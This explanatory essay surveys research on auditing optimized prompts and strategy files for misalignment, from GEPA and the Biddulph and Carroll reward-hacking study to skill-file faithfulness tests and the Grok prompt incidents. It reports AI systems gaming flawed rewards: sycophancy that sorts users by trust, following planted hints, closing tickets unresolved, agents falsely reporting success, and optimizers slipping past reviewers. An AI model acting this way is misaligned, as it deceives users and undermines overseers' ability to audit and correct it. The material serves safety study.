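The resulting prompts read much like advice to a new colleague. One is for a system that answers questions by searching for documents twice. According to this prompt, if the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the second search should name the region. Such prompts can also help models they were not optimized for. Prompts that GEPA had optimized for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for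 prompts optimized for that model directly. Much of the learned strategy must therefore be in the words themselves rather than in a quirk of one model.

However, a prompt's wording can have effects that no reader would expect. In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward so that GEPA searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics. The prompts still had to contain everything needed for the task and could not contradict it. The winning prompt added harmless trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. In most replies, the model copied the answer placeholder instead of filling it in. An auditor might find the trivia odd but would be unlikely to predict this result. The experiment shows that such prompts exist, but because GEPA was searching for a harmful prompt, it does not show that ordinary optimization often produces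 them.

The optimizer writes the prompts, so it also affects how readable they are. *Object Aligner* (2026), which uses GEPA with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the optimizer, calls using a strong model in this role the recommended practice. A strong model normally writes clear prose, and GEPA's score doesn't reward it for hiding what it has found.

### Three rewards with built-in flaws

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll used GEPA to find out whether a prompt would openly describe reward hacking. If an exploit raises the reward, the optimizer should discover it and write instructions for it. They built three training environments, each with a deliberate flaw in its reward:

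| Environment | Task | Flaw in the reward | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Half of the questions contain a hint towards a wrong answer, and the reward favours that answer | Follow the hint |
| Targeted Sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with mistaken or speculative beliefs | The reward favours agreeing with users who trust AI advice, but correcting sceptical users | Work out who is trusting and confirm what they believe |
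| Word Chain | Link words through common phrases, as in "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", then criticize the links | The model that grades the links also reads the criticism, and may reject a link because of it | Insist that every link is sound |

Real training could contain similar flaws. Exam questions can accidentally reveal the expected answer, and people may reward a chatbot for agreeing with them. The Word Chain reward encourages overconfidence because a model may lose points for admitting to a weak link.

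### A prompt that sorts users by trust

The clearest example comes from Targeted Sycophancy. Each simulated user has a "memory", a set of notes about how they acted on AI advice in the past. In one of the optimized prompts, the first step is to read these notes and decide which "reality" applies.

A user counts as a sceptic if the notes show them consulting doctors or lawyers, checking facts or following regulations. Under the prompt, the executor should "DEBUNK" a sceptic's suspicion by treating it as a delusion, a reaction to stress or an error of reasoning. A user who acts on advice "without review" or refuses outside help counts as a believer. The executor should "VALIDATE" a believer's suspicion by treating it as true and supporting it with talk of hidden knowledge or advanced technology.

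Both groups get the same serious, sympathetic tone and heavy use of bold type, but the prompt suggests therapy for sceptics and encryption or shielding for believers. In its sample replies, a sceptic who thinks their tiles are tracking them is told that there is no scientific evidence for this, while a believer is told that industrial surveillance is real and documented.

An auditor needs no special training to see the problem. Whether the executor confirms a belief depends on how trusting the user is, not on the evidence for it. This resembles the invented sales agent's rule about customers who never seek a second opinion, but an optimizer actually wrote this one.

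Biddulph and Carroll also developed a method that automatically removes parts of a prompt that do not contribute to the reward. Here it removed most of the formatting advice but kept the instructions for sorting users. The shorter prompt is quicker to read, and it also gives the auditor some evidence about faithfulness, because removing the sorting instructions should not have lowered the reward if the executor had been ignoring them.

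### Comparing prompts with chains of thought

Biddulph and Carroll tested whether an auditor would learn as much from the chain of thought of a model trained by RL as from an optimized prompt. They trained RL models in the same environments and compared them with GEPA-prompted models that hacked the reward about as often. They checked whether each optimized prompt described the exploit and whether the RL models' chains of thought mentioned it.

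In all three environments, a significant majority of the prompts that led to frequent hacking described the hacking, while RL models with similar hacking rates mentioned it less consistently. The study's written summary reports this difference without percentages. In Targeted Sycophancy, the RL models sometimes wrote in their chains of thought that they did not believe the user's claims, but they very rarely mentioned treating users differently depending on how trusting they were. Someone reading one of these conversations might notice the flattery but miss the different treatment, which only a comparison of trusting and sceptical users would reveal.

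The choice of environments favours the prompts over the chain of thought, because Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. Exploits in programming tasks usually take planning, so they are more likely to appear in the chain of thought, and the prompts' advantage could be smaller there. Although a significant majority of the prompts that led to frequent hacking described it, some did not, and an auditor who only read the prompts could have approved these.

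### Deleting the exploit

A developer who finds an exploit in a prompt can delete the exploit and keep the useful advice. Biddulph and Carroll call this prompt sanitization. In their experiments a language model edited the prompts, but a person could do it too, since each optimization run produces only one prompt.

Sanitization generally lowered the proxy reward, raised the true reward and made the model hack less often.

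The proxy reward fell, as one would expect if the deleted lines had earned points through the exploit. The true reward rose, so the edit did not simply make the model worse at everything. As an illustration, Biddulph and Carroll also sanitized the shortened sycophancy prompt. The sanitized prompt no longer sorts users. Its remaining advice, which now applies to every user instead of only sceptics, is to point out the lack of scientific evidence, refer to psychology or stress, and recommend steps such as therapy.

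Nobody can edit weights this precisely. Sanitization resembles the one-word change that fixed the Pong program, but it is less certain to work because a language model may interpret the remaining instructions in unexpected ways.

The improvement may also disappear if training continues with the same flawed reward. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* tested adding definitions of acceptable and unacceptable ways to persuade to a model's prompt. Before any RL, the definitions reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for one model and 13.8% for a larger one. The improvement did not last through 100 steps of RL that rewarded only changes in belief. That training changed the weights, but a flawed reward would also favor restoring a deleted exploit during prompt optimization. Finding an exploit in a prompt is therefore also a reason to repair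 the reward. In Hinted MMLU, developers could remove the hints from the questions, and in Word Chain they could hide the self-criticism from the grader. Either repair would also protect models later trained in the same environment.

### Learning from a trained model

GEPA makes a few large changes to a text, whereas RL makes many small changes to the weights, so GEPA can miss strategies that RL finds. Biddulph and Carroll therefore showed GEPA examples from a teacher model they had trained by RL on the same task. The examples partly closed the gap between GEPA's results and RL's. They helped even without the teacher's chain of thought, so the method might also work with a teacher whose reasoning is unreadable or absent.

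A developer could also use this method to investigate a model that is already trained. The optimizer would analyse the model's behaviour and write a prompt that makes another model behave similarly. That prompt would be a readable guess at what the first model learned, but it may miss a rare, dangerous behaviour, as a decision tree that imitates a network may.

### Where the prompts fell short

In two of the three environments, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as RL did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, though they also expect better methods to narrow the gap. One option is to optimize a scaffold, a program that calls a language model one or more times to complete a task.

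A second limitation is that the learned prompt may not mention habits the executor already has. In an early version of Word Chain, the task asked the executor to judge each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism, even before optimization. The flawed reward favoured this behaviour, but there was little need for the prompt to ask for it. Biddulph and Carroll solved this by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. The executor then criticized phrases honestly before optimization, so any later change had to come from the prompt. Outside an experiment, developers may not know which habits to look for.

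Telling a model not to hack its environment doesn't necessarily stop it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) placed two possible exploits in each of three games, Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, and gave five models different instructions. Some hacking continued even when the prompt explicitly forbade hacking and unintended behaviour.

Sanitization sometimes left remnants, pieces of text that still encouraged the exploit after its main description was gone. In Hinted MMLU, some hints were fake Python scripts that seemed to grade the answer. One remnant described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". It contained no instruction to copy the answer from the script, but the model did so more often when the sentence was there. In Targeted Sycophancy, advice to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make the model support users' beliefs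 with pseudoscience. Sample replies that demonstrated an exploit could also encourage it.

Hacking still fell in these cases but did not stop. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person could notice the odd passages and ask whether they might be exploits. That seems reasonable for a single prompt, particularly if the auditor knows the task, since the grading-script sentence looks harmless to someone who has never seen the questions. An auditor could also remove a suspicious sentence, run the executor again and see whether its behaviour changes.

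None of GEPA's prompts in the study was completely unreadable. Other optimizers can produce strings of random-looking characters that reliably change a model's behaviour, because they search for effective text whether or not it makes sense. Biddulph and Carroll do not expect this from a language model that rewrites prompts, unless someone trains it to write illegible ones. Illegible prompts would be a risk if developers used RL to improve the optimizer and rewarded it only for the executor's score.

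### Learning safety rules from warnings

GEPA finds whatever the reward favours, which may be harmful. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tested whether a similar loop could learn written safety rules if the agent also received warnings. The method, EPO-Safe, keeps the model's weights fixed and works in rounds:

1. The agent attempts a task several times, following its current written rules.
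2. After each attempt, it sees the ordinary reward and a list of any steps that were dangerous. Each warning is a single bit, yes or no, with no explanation.
3. A language model compares the attempts, guesses what caused the warnings and writes a new set of at most ten rules.

The rules are the agent's only memory between rounds, so everything it learns from experience must be in them. In the main experiments, the agent started with the single rule "Navigate to the target efficiently" and had three rounds of three attempts each.

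Gallego used five small grid worlds in which the visible reward can differ from a hidden score that includes safety. The table gives the median hidden score over three runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the "reward only" condition, the agent revised its rules in the same way but never saw a warning.

| World | Unsafe behaviour | Fixed instructions | Reward only | With warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
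| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner, where it gets stuck | 38 | 35 | 43 |
| Off Switch | Pressing a button that prevents interruption | 38 | 38 | 42 |
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden route when nobody is watching | 17 | 17 | 25 |
| Boat Race | Going round the track the wrong way | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky & Gold | Taking an item that makes later moves random | −4 | 44 | 44 |

With warnings, the agent did at least as well as in the other conditions in every world. Its results were least reliable in Absent Supervisor. Gallego writes that the agent reached the safe score of 41 there with both models tested. All three runs with Google's Gemini 3 Flash did, but the detailed results for Claude show a median of 25 and a range from 17 to 41.

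The results give only mixed support to Gallego's further conclusion that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. In Boat Race, one agent's hidden score fell from 20 to −10 over two revisions of its rules. Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the agent had adopted a worse strategy by both measures. In five office and programming scenarios, reward-only agents triggered no more warnings at the median than agents with fixed instructions. In one of these scenarios, closing a support ticket earned more visible reward than resolving it. Gemini closed every ticket both with fixed instructions and after reflecting on reward alone, but resolved every ticket when it could also reflect on warnings.

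The rules from the reward-only condition show how hard it can be to recognize misalignment. One rule in Side Effects was "Never move away from the goal's direction." This forbids the detour that would keep the box out of the corner, but it sounds like sensible navigation advice, so an auditor would need to know the layout of the world to see the problem.

The rules learned from warnings were easier to check. In Side Effects, the agent correctly worked out that entering the box's cell from the north was dangerous and entering from the west was safe, which is more specific than a general instruction to be careful with boxes. In Off Switch, however, the agent learned only that cell B is a hazard. It did not learn that B contains a button that prevents interruption, or that an agent should not disable its own off switch. The rule produces the right behaviour in this world, but might not help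 in one where the button is somewhere else.

Someone must also provide the warnings, and developers who can already identify every dangerous action might as well write the rules themselves. Gallego replies that it is often easier to recognize a dangerous action than to explain what makes it dangerous. For example, a reviewer can flag a bad push without working out that the direction of the push matters. In these experiments, however, the warnings came from the hidden score, whereas real reviewers will make mistakes.

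Gallego tested the effect of false warnings. When half of all harmless steps triggered one, the hidden score fell by 15% on average, but by 59% in Absent Supervisor. Some agents responded with a rule to treat an action as dangerous only if it led to warnings in at least two attempts. This rule filters out false warnings, but it would also make an agent ignore a real hazard that had come up only once. Gallego did not test missed warnings but suspects they would do more harm, because an agent can't write a rule about a danger that was never flagged.

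## Whether the written strategy governs the behaviour

A language model given a strategy file may ignore a rule, interpret it in a way the reader did not expect, or do something important that no rule mentions. Researchers can test whether the file describes the model's behaviour faithfully and completely by changing the text and watching what the model does.

### Changing one rule at a time

The simplest test is to run the executor on the same tasks with and without a rule. If the behaviour changes, the rule had an effect. If it stays the same, either the executor ignored the rule or it would have acted that way anyway. Reversing the rule helps to separate these cases, because an executor that ignores the rule should ignore the reversed version too. A third test replaces the rule with an irrelevant one of similar length, since any extra text may improve a model's performance.

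Hu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Use or Skill Theater?*, applied a fuller set of edits to skill files. They gave models logic and mathematics problems with no skill file, with a correct one, and with five altered versions:

- a paraphrase with the same meaning
- a misleading version that allows the model to apply a rule backwards
- the correct instructions under a different name
- different instructions under the correct name
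- a complete file for another subject

The models' answers followed a file's instructions more reliably than its name. After each answer, Hu and colleagues asked the model whether it had used the file. The replies depended strongly on whether a file was available, and often stayed the same when the file's influence changed. Sometimes a file changed the answer but the model didn't credit it, which Hu and colleagues call silent uptake, and sometimes the model credited a file that had changed nothing, which is called performative use. Searching the model's reasoning for mentions of the file did not identify the answers that depended on it, and neither did asking another model to judge. Editing the file and seeing whether the answer changes is therefore a better test of its influence than reading transcripts.

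### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of four lines in the heat-pump company's strategy file affect the sales agent. For each version of each line, the auditor runs 400 simulated conversations. Half of the customers seek a second opinion.

| Line in the file | Measurement | As written | Deleted | Reversed | Irrelevant line instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
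| "Favour customers who never seek a second opinion" | Follow-up rate for these customers minus the rate for the others, in percentage points | 32 | 3 | −29 | 4 |
| "Mention running costs in every quote" | Quotes that mention them | 91% | 90% | 89% | 92% |
| "Reply in the customer's language" | Replies that do so | 97% | 96% | 12% | 97% |
| "Learn from earlier sales" | Conversations that end in a contract | 30% | 22% | 29% | 30% |

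The first line drives the behaviour. The agent's favouritism almost disappears without it and changes direction when the auditor reverses it.

The second line accompanies the behaviour without causing it, because the agent mentions running costs regardless of what the file contains. If this habit were harmful, deleting the line would make the file look better without changing the agent.

Deleting the third line also has no effect, but reversing it changes the agent's behaviour, so the agent reads the line but would reply in the customer's language without it. The line might still matter if the company switched to an executor with different defaults.

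The fourth line increases sales, but its meaning can't be the reason, because replacing it with an irrelevant line or even reversing the fourth line also increases them.

Small differences in the table mean little, because a model may respond differently each time. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) describes a way to handle this for coding agents. For each of ten requirements, the researchers start two identical copies of a software environment and give the agent the same requirement in both, but load the skill file in only one. If the file had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to favour either side, and the chance of all ten favouring the same side would be 2 in 1,024.

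Average scores can also hide an effect. If a file changes 20 answers out of 100, correcting 10 and spoiling 10, accuracy stays the same. Hu and colleagues therefore count changed answers separately from improved ones. An auditor looking for misalignment should do this too, since a harmful strategy may not lower the score. The auditor should also run the unedited file twice to see how many answers change by chance.

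### Stored lessons that agents barely use

Agents store some of their experience from earlier tasks as raw records, such as the steps of a successful attempt, and some as short lessons that a language model has drawn from those records. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on each kind, using four agent designs and nine benchmarks.

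The researchers emptied the raw records, shuffled their steps, or swapped in records of unrelated tasks. They also emptied the lessons, garbled their key parts, or replaced them with irrelevant advice or meaningless characters such as "%$#&". On most tasks, removing or replacing the raw records sharply reduced success, but tampering with the lessons usually made little difference. Larger models performed better overall but also made little use of the lessons.

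One possible explanation is that the records crowded out the lessons. To check this, Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank, which stores only lessons. Removing the lessons reduced success on all four groups of web tasks, but garbled lessons, irrelevant lessons and meaningless characters worked about as well as the real lessons.

An agent that mainly imitates its raw records, rather than following its written lessons, poses a serious problem for inspection. Auditors would most like to read the lessons, because a lesson can state a strategy in one sentence, whereas a reader of the records has to work it out from dozens of actions. But an auditor who approves such an agent's lessons has checked the wrong text, and deleting a bad lesson may not stop the behaviour while the records still demonstrate it.

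Zhao and colleagues suggest three causes. First, many lessons are too vague to guide a particular decision. Second, measurements inside the model indicated that lessons had little influence on its output, while the steps of the current task had the most. Third, the model already knows enough to do some tasks without relying on experience. On two question-answering benchmarks, no edit to either kind of experience changed the score by more than five points out of 100.

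However, most of these results measure success, and an agent can behave differently while succeeding equally often. Zhao and colleagues also examined tasks where an agent succeeded without lessons but failed with them. For the model Qwen3-32B on shopping tasks, they attributed 79% of these failures to lessons that distracted the agent from the user's goal. So the lessons probably affect some decisions, and an auditor can't dismiss a sinister lesson just because deleting it leaves the success rate unchanged.

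### Rules that executors follow

Specific instructions can have a much clearer effect. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) describes a skill file that teaches an agent to type `hf` instead of the older command `huggingface-cli`. The agent reliably used the old command without the file, but switched to the new one across several kinds of task when given it. This rule names an exact action and goes against the agent's habit, which makes its influence easy to see.

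Agents may even rely too much on a file. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites a study by Xu and Wu in which two coding agents followed an out-of-date instruction file in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the share of choices that matched the actual code from 4% to 91%.

An agent may not follow a rule even when it is part of its written strategy. In *TellOnce* (2026), coding agents that received learned rules as text still had violation rates of 50% to 85% on one benchmark, depending on the model. Checking the agents' work and intervening lowered the range to 35% to 69%. An auditor should therefore test whether an agent follows a reassuring rule before treating the rule as evidence of safe behaviour.

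The executor's own expectations make some rules easier to follow than others. In *ICLWorld* (2026), models playing the number game 2048 did far better with a rule to maximize the score, a common aim of the game, than with a less common rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. When the researchers removed the rules from their computer tasks, a few runs still succeeded because the agent's default matched the missing rule. For example, three models that had to merge conflicting records found a file of timestamps and kept the newer value in each field. If the prompt had included the rule, an auditor might have attributed this choice to the rule.

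*Skill or Skip?* (2026) compared runs of the same tasks with and without access to skill files. Most outcomes did not change, and the effects were concentrated in a small set of tasks. An auditor who tests a rule only on ordinary tasks may conclude that it does nothing and miss its effect on a few unusual ones.

### Effects that the text does not mention

Editing individual rules mainly tests faithfulness and can't reveal a strategy that was never in the file. One test of completeness is to remove the whole file and see which behaviours remain. If the sales agent still pushes trusting customers harder than others without the file, the habit comes from its weights or some other part of the system.

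Text can also cause a behaviour without describing it. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with one to ten earlier tasks of the same kind in their history stopped checking their tool's results. The researchers then changed how the tool worked without telling the agents, and the experienced agents failed but reported success. When the tool's documentation was incomplete, they did worse than agents with no experience.

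A history of successful tasks contains no instruction to stop checking. Someone who read it would find accurate examples of a tool working properly. The history resembles the remnants that encouraged exploits after Biddulph and Carroll had sanitized their prompts, except that here the ordinary storing of what worked was enough to cause the problem. Deleting one example at a time might not expose the effect, though deleting the whole history would.

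### Editing a robot's written reasoning

The same method works on text that a system writes just before it acts. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot arm. The model receives a camera image and an instruction, writes a short piece of reasoning, and then chooses a series of movements. The researchers changed the names of objects in the instruction or the reasoning, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". They then measured how often the robot completed the original task in simulation.

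| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Unedited | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names changed | 76.5% |
| Object names changed | Based on the changed instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names changed | Replaced with reasoning based on the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last two rows, the robot received the same wrong instruction, but restoring the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 points, with an improvement on all ten tasks. The written reasoning therefore influenced the robot's movements.

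The written strategy was not the only influence on the behaviour. Success remained 38 points below the unedited runs, while Trinh and colleagues had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points. The replacement text was also given to the model in a slightly different way, which may have affected the size of the improvement.

The effect also depended on what other information the model had. In earlier runs on this set of tasks, where only language identifies the goal, changing the names in the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points. On three other sets, the same change lowered it by between 3.2 and 6.2 points. An auditor who ran the test only on those three sets could easily underestimate how much the text matters.

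### When the readable text is only a translation

An older experiment shows that a readable version of a strategy can be badly misleading. A continuous prompt is a list of numbers that a language model receives in place of words. Training adjusts the numbers directly, so they usually don't correspond to any actual text. A person can read the prompt by replacing each group of numbers with the word whose numerical code is closest.

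Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that this translation can be almost anything. They trained continuous prompts for the language model GPT-2 by minimizing

task error + γ × distance from a chosen text

where γ sets how much the resemblance to the chosen text counts. The 62 chosen texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences. Across five classification tasks, the prompts generally lost less than 2% of their accuracy, while their translations overlapped with the chosen text by about 94% or more. The overlap was lower, at 86%, for one of the five. A prompt that sorted film reviews into positive and negative could thus read as instructions for an unrelated job. Larger models made such mismatches easier to produce.

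The researchers were looking for misleading prompts, so the result does not show how often they arise by accident. The problem arises when a prompt is optimized as numbers and an auditor trusts a translation of those numbers into words. Ordinary prompts avoid it because the model receives the same words that the auditor reads.

### Readable edits with unexpected effects

An auditor can see exactly what has changed in an ordinary prompt and still misjudge the consequences. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to improve a system's score: training its weights, generating several answers and selecting the highest-scoring one, and revising its prompt. Wahi argues that prompts have an advantage because reviewers can inspect them directly. But one new line may change behaviour a great deal and a long addition almost not at all, so limiting the number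 of edits does not limit the change in behaviour.

A small change in behaviour may do more harm than a large one. Wahi gives an example with three possible outputs that are equally likely at first. All are worthless, but a faulty scorer gives the second output full marks. One revision makes the first output 70% likely and the others 15% each. Another raises the second output from 33% to 40%. The first revision changes behaviour over twenty times as much by a standard measure of distance, but only the second makes the wrongly scored output more likely. The example is mathematical, and the paper reports no new experiments with language models.

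The general type of an edit does not help much in predicting its effect. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed 2,095 prompt revisions from one optimization system and checked the patterns against another 17,708 from two others. In tasks that involve following a sequence of steps, adding redundant information was associated with results about six percentage points worse. In commonsense tasks the association tended to be positive, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Gong and Wen do not claim that the edits caused these differences. Optimizers often add certain instructions after a prompt has failed, so those instructions may appear harmful because the prompt was already performing badly. Deleting a rule as an experiment avoids this problem, because the researcher decides which prompts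 lose it.

### Higher scores without better work

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report, describes several months of running self-improving agents, mostly for reviewing contracts. One language model revised the agents' prompts, and another judged much of their work. One revision added an instruction to surround every explanation with stock phrases containing the judge's preferred terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

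Another optimizer was supposed to bring an automated code-quality judge's scores closer to reference ratings. It replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 out of 5 every time. Those default scores happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real scores. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder prompt as the best one.

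Reading the text would expose both of these failures, and a human reviewer did catch the second. A third was harder to see because the prompt was missing rules, as the Seaquest program was missing one, and contained no bad line for an auditor to find. A data error had marked an agent's correct finding about missing tax clauses as a mistake, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

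In Wahi's finished design, a language model must approve each revision before it takes effect, but this review did not catch every harmful revision. The system's records include six that it reversed because they had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi concludes that "no reading of a patch establishes how it will behave". The evidence comes from one practitioner's own systems, with 9 to 100 test cases per set, so it is only weak evidence of how common such failures are elsewhere.

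### Pressure that could make the text less readable

A reasonable reply to the worst of these cases is that Khashabi and colleagues set out to produce misleading prompts, and did so by adjusting numbers. When a language model writes a strategy under no pressure to conceal it, the text has so far been mostly readable. This was true of the GEPA prompts that Biddulph and Carroll studied, and the worst revisions in Wahi's report were easy enough to understand once someone read them.

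That could change if the optimizer needs an auditor's approval. If the auditor misses 10% of harmful revisions and the optimizer gets three independent attempts at one, the chance that at least one attempt passes is about 27% (1 − 0.9³). The chance could be higher if the auditor explains each rejection, because the optimizer can then reword whatever caused the objection. Wahi's system returns objections for up to three attempts, and Wahi acknowledges that such a loop can satisfy the reviewer instead of improving the work. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the process keeps whichever wording passes.

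Strict length limits could have a similar effect to training the optimizer only on the executor's score, by favouring abbreviations that the executor understands better than people do.

Developers can reduce the first kind of pressure by keeping the auditor's objections away from the optimizer. If the auditor finds an exploit, the developers can stop the run and repair the reward instead of asking for another draft. They can also repeat the deletion and reversal tests on the final text, since a rule that has become harder to recognize may still change what the executor does.

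## Version histories and changes after the audit

An auditor who approves a strategy file approves one version of it. If the system keeps learning, it may be using a different version a month later. Saving old versions doesn't prevent this, but it lets the auditor see what has changed and lets the developer restore one of them.

### What a version history adds

An auditor can read a diff, a list of the lines that differ between two versions, instead of rereading the whole file. A revision that changes two lines out of forty takes a minute to review. If each version also has a date and a reason for the change, people who notice odd behaviour can check what changed shortly before it began, and why. Developers can run the same tests on every version and restore an earlier one while they investigate.

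Saved versions also make it quick to find where a fault began. Suppose the approved version passes a test and the 64th version after it fails. Testing the version halfway between them shows which half of the history contains the change. Repeating this on that half finds the first faulty version in six tests, provided the fault persisted once it appeared.

Developers can test and restore saved copies of weights in the same way, but they don't have a diff that a person can read. Some researchers are trying to produce one by comparing weights before and after training.

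### Three small changes to the sales agent's file

Suppose the auditor of the invented heat-pump company approves the strategy file, and each of the next three weekly revisions adds one line. After each revision, the company tests the agent on two groups of simulated customers, one with an adviser who will look over the quote and one without. The last two columns show how many customers the agent asks to sign within a day.

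| Version | Line added | Recorded reason | With adviser | Without adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | None | None | 31% | 30% |
| 1 | "Ask whether anyone else will look over the quote." | Advisers wanted data that the quotes left out | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | "If so, send the full technical data and wait for the customer to reply." | Customers disliked reminders while they were taking advice | 12% | 30% |
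| 3 | "Phone all other customers the same day and offer to complete the contract on the call." | Slow follow-up was losing sales | 11% | 74% |

Each line has a sensible reason, and the second is considerate. Together, they make the agent find out which customers have nobody to check the quote and press them to sign before they find someone. The result is much like the earlier rule about second opinions, but it doesn't appear in any single line. The diff for version 3 doesn't show who "all other customers" are.

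The auditor should compare each new version with the last approved one as well as the previous one, so that changes spread over several versions appear together. Test results need the same two comparisons. If the company accepts any version whose gap between the groups is within two points of last week's, the gap can grow by 20 points in ten weeks without triggering an alarm.

Restoring the approved file removes the three lines, but the agent may still imitate any records it keeps of successful sales. The weekly revision may also produce the same lines again, because signatures still count toward its score.

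### The changes to Grok's instructions

In 2025, changes to a system prompt caused two public failures of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. The case shows how well outsiders and xAI itself could trace a deployed system's behaviour to its written instructions. It provides little evidence about what an optimizer would learn, because people wrote those instructions.

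The first change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. An unauthorized edit to the prompt directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company statement in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The article *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations* quotes part of the reported instruction, which applied "even if the query is unrelated".

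Anyone who read that instruction would have expected off-topic remarks, but xAI did not yet publish its prompts, and the edit had bypassed the company's review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes a similar edit from February that briefly made Grok censor sources about Musk and Donald Trump spreading misinformation. After the May incident, xAI began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a site where developers keep code and its history, and invited the public to comment on every change.

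Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". The programmer Simon Willison, whose weblog (2026) collects his posts about xAI, guessed on 10 July that the problem came from this line and another telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased.

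The guess was a reasonable reading of the public text, but xAI's explanation was different. The company statement that Willison (2025) quotes blamed three other instructions:

- Grok is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Grok should pick up on how a post is written and match it in the reply.
- Grok should answer as a person would and hold the reader's interest, without going over what the post already contains.

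According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other software brought back outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours. Willison points out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of published prompts. xAI's GitHub page describes the repository as holding the prompts for the bot on X, so readers had good reason to think they were seeing the prompts in use, but xAI copied prompts there by hand. Willison recommends publishing each prompt automatically when it goes into use.

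The company found the cause through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes, like the deletion tests in the previous section. Running a fixed set of hostile posts through each new version might have caught the problem before release, but only if the test used the full text the model received.

Someone who read the three instructions beforehand would probably have expected rudeness. A careful reader might also have realized that a bot told to reflect the tone of a post will answer an extremist in the same tone, but few would have predicted "MechaHitler". The software developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into racism. If he is right, the weights were part of the cause, and comparing versions of the prompt would not reveal that. xAI called the root cause independent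 of the underlying language model, according to a copy of its statement on the private site *Groks instructies*. That could be true of what changed on 7 July without explaining why Grok reacted so badly.

The public history worked much better a week later, when Willison could match two problems in the new version, Grok 4, to dated changes. The model sometimes searched the web for its surname and found the MechaHitler meme, or looked up Musk's views when someone asked for its own. xAI explained both problems and published the lines it had added, including an instruction to base answers on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

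### Recording why a prompt changed

An optimizer's history may show which prompts scored better without showing why it changed them. *Reflection in the Dark* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier. One of GEPA's official starting prompts has the model give its final answer before its working, so it commits to an answer before reasoning. On school mathematics problems, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 23.8% with this prompt and 13.5% after GEPA revised it. GEPA kept adding advice about careful calculation and never corrected the order.

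Liu and colleagues' alternative, VISTA, attaches a hypothesis to each revision:

1. A language model examines failed attempts and proposes three possible causes, each with a label such as "format" or "reasoning". About nine in ten come from a hand-written list of common failures, and the rest are free guesses.
2. A second model writes a revised prompt for each proposed cause.
3. VISTA tests the revisions on the same small set of problems and picks the one with the largest gain, if any of them helped.
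4. If that prompt also holds up on a separate set of problems, VISTA stores it with its label and its gain.

In about a fifth of rounds, VISTA instead tries a prompt written from scratch, in case the starting prompt is itself the problem.

VISTA raised the score to 87.6%, and its history records a proposed cause and a measured effect for each change. However, most of the improvement depended on the hand-written list. With free guesses alone, the score was 23.0%. When Liu and colleagues corrected the order in the starting prompt by hand, the model scored 85.6% without any optimization, and neither optimizer added more than two points.

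A label is only a guess about why a revision helped. VISTA keeps any revision that raises the score, so if the reward has a flaw, it could store an exploit under an innocent label such as "task instructions". Liu and colleagues did not test this. An auditor could still use the history to decide which revisions to read first, since a large gain from a small change needs explaining.

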